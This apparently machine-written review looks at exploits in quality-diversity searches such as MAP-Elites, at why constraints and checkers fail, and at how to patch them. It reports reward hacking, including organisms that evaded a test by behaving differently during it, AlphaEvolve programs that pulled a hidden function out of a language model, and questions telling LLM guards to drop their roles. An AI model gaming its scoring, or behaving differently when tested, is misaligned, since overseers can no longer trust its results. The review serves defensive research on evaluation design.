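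*Solutions of DC OPF are Never AC Feasible* (2019) proves that a schedule from DC optimal power flow, together with the voltages the DC model assumes, never exactly satisfies the AC equations. The gap grows as the grid becomes more heavily loaded. Bannmüller and colleagues applied an easier test, which required only that the AC model could find some schedule for the same arrangement, even if it differed from the DC schedule. For their unsolvable elites, the AC model found no schedule.

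The AC power-flow search is the most surprising case because it used accurate physics but still kept the most unsolvable elites. A power-flow calculation can converge even when lines are badly overloaded, and it does not test whether any schedule could remove the overload. An arrangement that no schedule could fix can therefore receive a poor score instead of the −10⁹ penalty.

In 199 of the 200 runs, the same search found no arrangement with less AC overload than the unchanged grid. An operator who took its best-scoring elite would have saved nothing but avoided the extra cost that often came with the DC power-flow elite.

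Bannmüller and colleagues may have made feasibility unusually hard to predict by how they built the operating points. For each one, they raised demand in steps and kept the last level at which the unchanged grid was still solvable and at least five lines were at their limit. Many rearrangements will probably make a grid this heavily loaded unsolvable. The models predicted feasibility more accurately on the 793-bus grid. The researchers suggest this grid may be less sensitive to splitting substations, but they also used its standard operating point without raising demand.

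Each search had the same number of generations, so the experiment does not compare the models over equal running time. DC power flow is fast, so a search using it could run for many more generations in ToOp's three minutes. Extra generations might find better arrangements, but they could also find more like A and C, which score well for the wrong reason. Bannmüller and colleagues also left out line and generator failures, which ToOp includes.

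### Accuracy on the designs that the search visits

Bannmüller and colleagues tried to predict whether a fast model is good enough for a search before using it, based on how well it ranks arrangements. MAP-Elites only compares solutions within a cell, so a model can get every cost wrong and still fill the archive correctly if it ranks the arrangements within each cell correctly.

They measured agreement between the model and the reference with Kendall's τ, the rank correlation that Nasir and colleagues used to compare game-playing agents. τ is 1 if the two rank every pair of arrangements the same way and 0 if they agree on half the pairs. This version also corrects for ties, which are common because all unsolvable arrangements have the same score. They calculated τ in each cell with at least eight solved arrangements and took the median over the cells.

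They did this on two collections of arrangements. The first contained every arrangement the search evaluated using AC optimal power flow. A researcher could build such a collection once and use it to test any new model. The second contained every arrangement the search evaluated using the model under test.

τ predicted which models would perform best in a search only when it was computed on the second collection, not the first. The AC power-flow score changed most, agreeing with the reference far better on the first collection than on the arrangements that its own search had visited.

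At a typical operating point, only 11% to 14% of the arrangements from a model's own search also appeared in the reference search. A test on the reference collection is therefore a poor guide to how well the model will perform on the arrangements it has to evaluate.

Selection probably accounts for much of the drop. If a model wrongly gives some arrangements a high score, the search keeps them and produces more like them, so the model's mistakes become more common in the archive than in an ordinary sample. The *Super Mario Bros.* searches selected for the playing agent's most consistent mistakes in the same way. The drop may also occur because a search tends to produce arrangements of similar quality, which are harder for any approximate model to rank. The experiment cannot separate these two causes, and it used only one seed per operating point.

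The more useful of the two measurements is available only after the search has finished, and it requires running the slow reference model on the arrangements that the search visited. This uses much of the computation that the fast model was supposed to save. SAIL simulates a few airfoils in each round of the search and uses the results to correct its model. ToOp keeps the same DC model throughout, no matter how many candidates fail the AC check.

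### How far diversity makes up for a poor model

An archive gives the designer alternatives to the best-scoring solution. On the 118-bus grid, the power-flow searches often kept an arrangement that lowered the cost, even when their best-scoring elite raised it. In the example above, A would displace B if they shared a cell, but the archive keeps B if it needs a different number of splits.

At some operating points, the cheapest elite from a power-flow search was better than the cheapest one from an optimal-power-flow search. For several generations of one run, some elites from the AC power-flow search were better than those from the search that used the reference model, so a search that scores every arrangement with the reference model can still miss good ones.

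To find the good arrangement, the operator has to run the reference model on the finished archive. That takes at most 225 runs here, far fewer than using the model throughout the search would take. The operator could also look for qualities that no model includes. *Addressing Model Inaccuracies in Transmission Network Reconfiguration via Diverse Alternatives* (Bannmüller, Cunat and colleagues, 2025) proposes generating varied arrangements and using an expert's feedback to improve later suggestions, because the software may lack some of the operator's constraints and preferences.

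A final check is limited to the solutions in the archive. In the 793-bus run that Bannmüller and colleagues plot, every elite from the power-flow searches was at least as expensive as the unchanged grid, so even the most thorough check would have given the operator no cheaper option than keeping the existing switch settings.

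## Whether constraints remove exploits or redirect the search

A constraint changes which solutions may enter a cell, but MAP-Elites still keeps the one with the highest score. If the search rejects infeasible solutions and runs for long enough, the elite of each cell is

the x with the highest f(x) among all x that belong in the cell and pass the checker

An exploit stays in its cell if it passes the checker and outscores every solution there that works the way the designer wanted. A new constraint removes the exploit only if the exploit violates it. The highest-scoring remaining solution then fills the cell, and it may be another exploit.

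### One cell, three exploits

Suppose the best intended solution for a cell scores 60, and three exploits, A, B and C, score 95, 90 and 70. The designer bans each exploit after finding it in the archive, then runs the search again:

| Exploits banned | Elite | Score |
|---|---|---|
| none | exploit A | 95 |
| A | exploit B | 90 |
| A and B | exploit C | 70 |
| A, B and C | intended solution | 60 |

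The first two bans give the designer nothing useful. The score falls with each ban, even the third, after which the intended solution wins. Anyone who judged the constraints by fitness or QD-score would therefore conclude that all three did harm.

The designer only has to ban exploits that outscore the best intended solution. An exploit that scores 50 doesn't need to be banned once the search has found the intended solution. If a longer search improved the intended solution to 75, banning A and B would be enough. One broad rule can also remove several exploits. If A and B both involve falling over, a limit on how far the centre of mass may drop could exclude both.

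The table assumes that the search finds every solution. If a short run misses C, the intended solution takes the cell after two bans, but a longer run may still find C. An archive that appears free of exploits after a short run may therefore gain them later.

A MAP-Elites archive may contain different exploits in different cells, so the designer can ban several before the next run, whereas a search for a single best solution would show only one. However, the designer has to inspect many elites instead of one.

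A new constraint can have three results:

- No solution of the banned kind passes any more.
- Another exploit, which no constraint covers, takes the cell.
- A solution that breaks the constraint still passes because the checker is wrong.

Checker errors explain the *Super Mario Bros.* scenes that did not require their mechanic, and the power-grid elites that no schedule could make feasible. An attempt to evolve jumping creatures, described by Lehman and colleagues, shows one exploit replacing another. Peter Krcah first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but some produced tall towers that did not move. Krcah then scored the height reached by whichever block had started lowest, so standing still no longer helped. The next exploit was a creature with a heavy head on a long thin pole.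 It kicked off the ground and toppled head first, swinging its foot high into the air, and scored nearly ten times as much as the earlier jumps. Even if Krcah had banned this somersault, any other exploit that scored more than a 7 cm jump could have replaced it.

In other cases, evolution found the intended solution once the exploit was removed. In the video game *NERO*, robots evolved a wiggle that exploited a bug in the game engine and let them walk up vertical walls. After the developers fixed the bug, the robots walked around the walls. Lehman and colleagues picked their stories from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so the stories are not evidence of which result is more common.

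### What it takes to exclude a kind of exploit

A constraint excludes a kind of exploit completely if it meets four conditions:

- The rule covers every solution of that kind.
- The checker decides without error whether a solution obeys the rule.
- The search applies the checker to every solution before storing it.
- No solution can alter the checker.

A language model stores information about the text it has read in a cache. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) used OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, to evolve programs that decide which entries to keep when space is short. The scoring code accepted whatever list of entries a program returned, without checking that the list's length matched the space available.

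The search produced two different exploits, both of which relied on the scoring code not enforcing an output rule. The researchers added a check that the number of entries kept exactly equals the budget. This count is exact, so a program that returns too many entries now fails however it was written. The researchers also corrected the faulty line in two evolved programs and retested them, which preserved whatever else those programs did well.

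The fourth condition was less secure because OpenEvolve marks the part of a program that the search may change but does not enforce those marks when a language model submits edits to existing code. Lehman and colleagues report an older failure of this kind in GenProg, a program-repair system that scored programs by comparing their output with target files. One evolved program deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave perfect scores to that program and all the others. Constraints on a program's output cannot prevent this if the program can delete the target files.

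Some exact properties are difficult to check because computers round numbers. AlphaEvolve searched for ways to place as many equal spheres as possible so that they all touch a central one without overlapping. Georgiev and colleagues accepted an arrangement once its total overlap fell below about 10⁻²⁰, because they could then prove that an exact arrangement existed nearby. This gave them 593 spheres in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. Fioravanzo and Iacca's benchmark uses a tolerance of 0.0001 without such a proof, so a solution that passes may have no exactly feasible solution nearby.

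For another problem, Georgiev and colleagues tried a fast but unreliable checker that rounded numbers and a slower one that used exact fractions. A designer with a similar choice could use the fast checker during the search and the exact one on the finished archive, but an exploit that passed the fast checker may already have displaced a valid solution.

### Properties that the fitness leaves out

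*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves what happens to properties people value when a score omits them. In its model, the world has L attributes, s₁, …, s_L, and a person's utility U(s) rises with each. Limited resources impose the constraint C(s) ≤ 0. C also rises with every attribute, so when C(s) = 0, one attribute can grow only if another shrinks. Each attribute s_i has a minimum, b_i. An optimizer maximizes a substitute for U that rises with J of the attributes and ignores the rest.

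Their first theorem says that if the optimizer settles on a state s*, every ignored attribute k is at its minimum:

s*_k = b_k

If an ignored attribute were above its minimum, the optimizer could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that counts. This would increase the score, so the original state could not have been the best available.

In the paper's example, a recommendation system has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The person's utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. If all four are 5, utility is 20. Suppose none can go below zero and the system maximizes only the sum of the first two. Those two rise to about 7.1 each, the other two fall to zero, and utility drops to 14.1.

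A second theorem describes how low utility can fall. For any utility level u, however low, fully optimizing an incomplete score eventually pushes utility to u or below if an ignored attribute's minimum is low enough. This holds for every incomplete score exactly when, for every u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a compact set. Loosely, any large enough change to the world must either be infeasible or bring utility below u. Under some further conditions, diminishing returns on every attribute are enough to ensure this.

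The argument behind the first theorem applies within a cell whenever a design can trade an ignored property for a higher score. The lens system that was more than 20 metres thick may have gained performance from its thickness. If thickness still improved performance under a 10 cm limit, the theorem suggests that the elite would end up 10 cm thick. The limit would not constrain other ignored properties, such as weight or cost.

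Descriptors can also protect a property. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the optimizer keeps every ignored attribute at its starting value, and the score equals utility with those values filled in, every gain in score is a gain in utility. A descriptor similarly keeps one property within a cell's interval. With thickness as a descriptor, the archive would keep the best 2 cm lens even if a 20-metre lens scored higher. The designer still has to think of thickness, but doesn't have to choose a limit for it.

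Several of the theorem's assumptions do not hold for an archive. MAP-Elites has a limited budget, so it may stop before it reaches the best score. Many losses are bounded; for example, a game level cannot be much worse than unplayable. The model also assumes that the optimizer measures the included attributes correctly, so it does not cover checker errors.

The required trade-off may not exist either. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a program that covers an n × n grid with as few rectangles as possible, leaving exactly one square uncovered in every row and column. The program was meant to work for every n, but they scored it only on perfect squares, such as 4, 9 and 16. The result was optimal for all perfect squares and inconsistent for other values of n. It was still optimal for some of those other values, because doing badly on them brought no gain. *Evolving Local Corrections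 for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* likewise leaves it to mathematicians to prove that a pattern found on test cases holds in general.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider changing the score during optimization, which resembles adding constraints between runs. They prove that small gains in score improve utility if the score includes the attributes where a unit of resources currently helps the person most, and if the optimizer wastes nothing. The person must update the score before the world changes much. In MAP-Elites, one mutation can produce a very different design, so the guarantee does not apply. The result still supports using short runs and inspecting the designs after each one.

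### Organisms that stopped copying during the test

Charles Ofria's work with digital organisms is the clearest case of repeated patching. To study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations, he tried to delete every mutant that copied itself faster than its parent. Organisms could copy themselves faster by performing certain tasks.

| Version of the rule | Loophole | Result |
|---|---|---|
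| Test every mutant on the same inputs | Organisms stopped copying when they received those inputs | Copying rates rose after a period of stability |
| Test on random inputs like those in the main environment | Organisms performed the helpful tasks only some of the time | Rates rose again, though the rule worked better than before |
| Track copying rates along each line of descent in the main environment | None reported | The fix succeeded |

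The random inputs made the test more realistic, but it still sampled each organism only once. An organism that performed the helpful tasks half the time had a 50% chance of passing. Repeating the test would have caught most such organisms, but one that performed the tasks only 5% of the time would still have passed ten tests in a row about 60% of the time. Repetition would have limited how much an organism could gain from the exploit, but would not have removed it.

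The final rule worked because it measured the copying rate in the environment where the organisms lived, so behaving differently during a test no longer helped. This remedy is not always available, because a wing designer cannot build and fly every candidate and a game designer cannot have people play every level.

Ofria's case shows how selection can find a checker's errors. But the organisms competed to copy themselves and had no archive, so the case can't confirm how solutions replace one another within a MAP-Elites cell.

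### Loopholes in AlphaEvolve's scoring

AlphaEvolve is closer to MAP-Elites. Its developers say its store of programs draws on the algorithm, though *ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes that they give no further details. Georgiev and colleagues report several exploits in enough detail to show why some fixes worked.

One task concerned networks of points in which some pairs are linked. Three points that are all linked to each other form a triangle. For each share of possible links, the task was to find the smallest possible share of triangles. AlphaEvolve proposed 100 networks, and each gave one point on a graph of triangle share against link share. Under the first scoring rule, these points were joined with straight lines, and a smaller area under the lines scored better.

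The loophole was the use of straight lines between points. A large network with half of all possible links can avoid triangles almost entirely, but with two thirds of the links, at least 22.2% of all groups of three nodes must be triangles. A straight line between these two points gives 13.3% at 60% of the links, while the true minimum there is about 14.2%. AlphaEvolve placed its networks where the lines fell furthest below the true minimum.

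The researchers noticed because the resulting area was smaller than the area under the known correct curve. They could not have made this comparison on an unsolved problem.

Their new rule used a proven limit on how fast the minimum share of triangles, C, can rise. For link shares ρ and ρ′, with ρ no greater than ρ′,

C(ρ) ≤ C(ρ′) ≤ C(ρ) + 3(ρ′ − ρ)

Each network now gave a horizontal line to its left and a line with a slope of 3 to its right, and the score measured the area below all the lines. In the example, the two networks give 22.2% at 60% of the links, which is too high, but adding more networks can bring it down towards 14.2%. AlphaEvolve converged to the correct curve.

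The patch closed the whole loophole because no choice of networks can now score better than the true answer, so Georgiev and colleagues did not have to list the network placements that exploited the first rule.

Another task was to write a program that identifies a hidden mathematical function. The program could pay to evaluate the function at a point, or pay more to question a language model that had access to it. The researchers told the model not to reveal the function, but it still did in response to certain questions. The best programs were then designed mainly to extract the function from the model as quickly as possible.

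To fix this, Georgiev and colleagues accepted only "yes" or "no" from the model and treated any other answer as "yes". The model could no longer reveal the function in one reply, but it often answered wrongly, especially about complicated functions. The evolved program beat versions that could not question a model but was less reliable than the researchers had hoped.

An exploit can also win because the scoring undervalues the intended solution. In a logic puzzle, language models played three guards with different rules about when to tell the truth. An evolved program could ask two questions before choosing a door, and the best prize was $110. AlphaEvolve found questions that logically guarantee this prize, but they earned an average of only $83 because the models often misapplied their rules. Better wording raised the average to $94. AlphaEvolve eventually earned the full $110 with questions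 that instructed the guards to abandon their roles and tell the truth.

If the guards had followed their rules correctly, the logical questions would also have earned $110. The exploit could then at best have tied, and MAP-Elites does not replace an elite with a solution that only ties it. More accurate scoring could have protected the intended solution without banning anything.

### Safety margins and their cost

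A safety margin can guard against errors of a known size. If a scale is accurate to within 0.05 kg, accepting only brackets that it weighs at 1.95 kg or less ensures that none exceeds the 2 kg limit. However, this rule may reject any bracket that really weighs between 1.90 and 2 kg. The margin also does nothing about properties that no constraint covers.

Georgiev and colleagues used margins of this kind in a search for long cylinders that all touch each other. The search could have exploited rounding errors by making the cylinders nearly parallel, so they required every contact to lie within a cube with sides of length 100. The search still found seven equal cylinders that touch to within a tiny numerical error. This constraint would also have excluded any valid arrangement with contacts outside the cube.

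They used a cautious volume estimate for a three-dimensional version of the moving-sofa problem, which asks for the largest object that can pass through a corridor with two turns. Standard geometry software accumulated errors over thousands of small movements, so they counted only the small cells that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. This leaves out a little volume but avoids counting space that the object does not have. It guarantees a volume of at least 1.81, while their best estimate is 1.84.

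Restricting the search space can exclude solutions that the designer wants. In a problem about points and lines, Georgiev and colleagues avoided rounding errors by allowing only points with whole-number coordinates and lines described by fractions. Computers can check these exactly, but some valid arrangements do not fit on a whole-number grid.

In another problem, highly irregular functions received impossibly high scores because of errors in numerical integration. The researchers say they would now allow only step functions with fixed-width steps, which a computer can integrate exactly. The same restriction helped them improve several related results.

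Designers of robots and games may find it harder to judge whether a constraint would exclude useful solutions. A rule that requires a robot to use its feet would have excluded the elbow-walking gait, which is useful if the feet are damaged. If a designer is unsure whether a strange solution is an exploit, it may be better to give that kind of solution its own cells. An extra descriptor for the share of time spent on the elbows would keep that gait without letting it displace ordinary walkers. The designer could decide later which cells to use.

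### Using a second checker

A second checker helps most if it fails in different ways from the first. For a problem about overlapping triangles, Georgiev and colleagues calculated areas with a geometry library and checked the results by sampling many points. A bug in the library would probably not affect the sampling.

Suppose two checkers each wrongly pass 5% of exploits, and their errors are independent. Only 0.25% of exploits pass both, but if the search generates 10,000 exploits, about 25 still get through. If each checker also wrongly rejects 5% of intended solutions, requiring both to approve a solution loses almost 10% of the intended ones. The errors may not be independent, especially if both checkers use the same simulator or similar language models.

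*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) presents Vesper, a system that adds a second check to an evolutionary search for programs. After a program passes the normal evaluation, a separate AI agent reads its code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Programs that fail this check cannot become parents.

Barring exploits from breeding is meant to stop a single exploit with a very high score from dominating the next generation. The danger is smaller when MAP-Elites picks cells at random, because an exploit in one of 100 filled cells supplies only about 1% of parents. But an exploit that can't breed still keeps every intended solution with a lower score out of its cell, so the search must also remove it from the archive.

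### Rechecking after a new constraint

An archive can keep an exploit even after the designer has banned it. In the earlier example, exploit A scores 95. If the search applies the ban only to new solutions, A stays in its cell, and no permitted solution can replace it because the next best scores 90. The designer therefore has to recheck every stored elite whenever a constraint changes.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) uses an evolutionary search to evolve strategies under a set of rules while the researchers change which loopholes are closed. The published procedure scores each new strategy under the current rules, then keeps the highest-scoring strategies from the old and new ones together. It has no step for rescoring the old strategies, so unless the code rescores them anyway, a strategy that uses a closed loophole could keep its old score and its place.

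Removing A leaves an empty cell, because the search discarded the solutions that A had beaten. If a complete record of past solutions existed, a designer who added a constraint could search it for the best permitted solution for each cell and continue from there. This would take extra evaluations, but probably fewer than finding those solutions again. *AgenticEvolve* (2026), which uses MAP-Elites grids to evolve programs, keeps such a record, with the code and result of every submitted program, including those whose evaluation failed.

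In one run of the cache project, the researchers classified a program from iteration 1,264 as an exploit and instead reported one from iteration 1,073, which the search had since discarded. They caution that they cannot tell from only one run whether the earlier program was a reliable result or a lucky one.

Rechecking must cover the whole archive, not just the cell where the designer noticed the exploit, because the exploit's descendants may have spread to other cells. If the designer has relaxed or corrected a rule, rechecking should also include solutions that previously failed.

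### Whether infeasible parents help exploits

Breeding infeasible solutions near the feasibility boundary may make loopholes easier to find. This is an inference that no experiment seems to have tested.

Suppose a designer limits lens thickness to 10 cm after the search has found the 20-metre design. Rejection removes that design from the archive. Constrained MAP-Elites can instead move it to the infeasible population, where selection favours thinner descendants. Some of these may become lenses the designer wants, but others may meet the thickness limit and still inherit a different unrealistic feature that no rule covers.

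Checker errors could make the problem worse, as may have happened with the evolved weapon pairs that passed after one lucky match. That study did not compare the number of false passes between runs with and without an infeasible population.

The effect may be smaller, however, because FI-2Pop ignores fitness when it picks infeasible parents and so does not specifically favour those likely to produce high-scoring exploits. With a pass-or-fail checker, selection also cannot favour the infeasible solutions closest to passing. Some exploits are far from the constraint boundary. For example, GenProg's programs that slept forever were well within the processor-time limit because they used none.

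Researchers could settle the question by putting a known fault in a checker, running MAP-Elites with and without an infeasible population, and counting how many evaluations each version needs before an elite exploits the fault. They would also need to count the intended solutions each version finds, since an infeasible population might help the search find those faster too.

### Measuring exploit rates

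No published study seems to have compared how often exploits occur in MAP-Elites with and without constraints. The cases above show that constraints can exclude exploits and that new exploits can replace the excluded ones, but not how often either happens.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in the evaluation of language models, says that studies of such exploits should report:

- whether the system could inspect the tests or scoring code
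- the number of independent runs
- the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit
- whether the behaviour continues after researchers close the loophole

On a benchmark of tool use, the language model DeepSeek-V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6%, and a related version with extra reinforcement learning had a rate of 13.9%. These figures compare two models, so they do not measure the effect of adding a constraint.

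A comparison for MAP-Elites would have to report both the number of exploits and their share of filled cells, because constraints can also empty cells. Suppose an archive has 100 filled cells without a constraint, 40 of them with exploits, and 50 filled cells with the constraint, 30 of them with exploits. The number of exploits has fallen by a quarter, but their share has risen from 40% to 60%. The number of cells with intended solutions has fallen from 60 to 20, so the constrained archive has 40 fewer intended solutions but only 10 fewer exploits.
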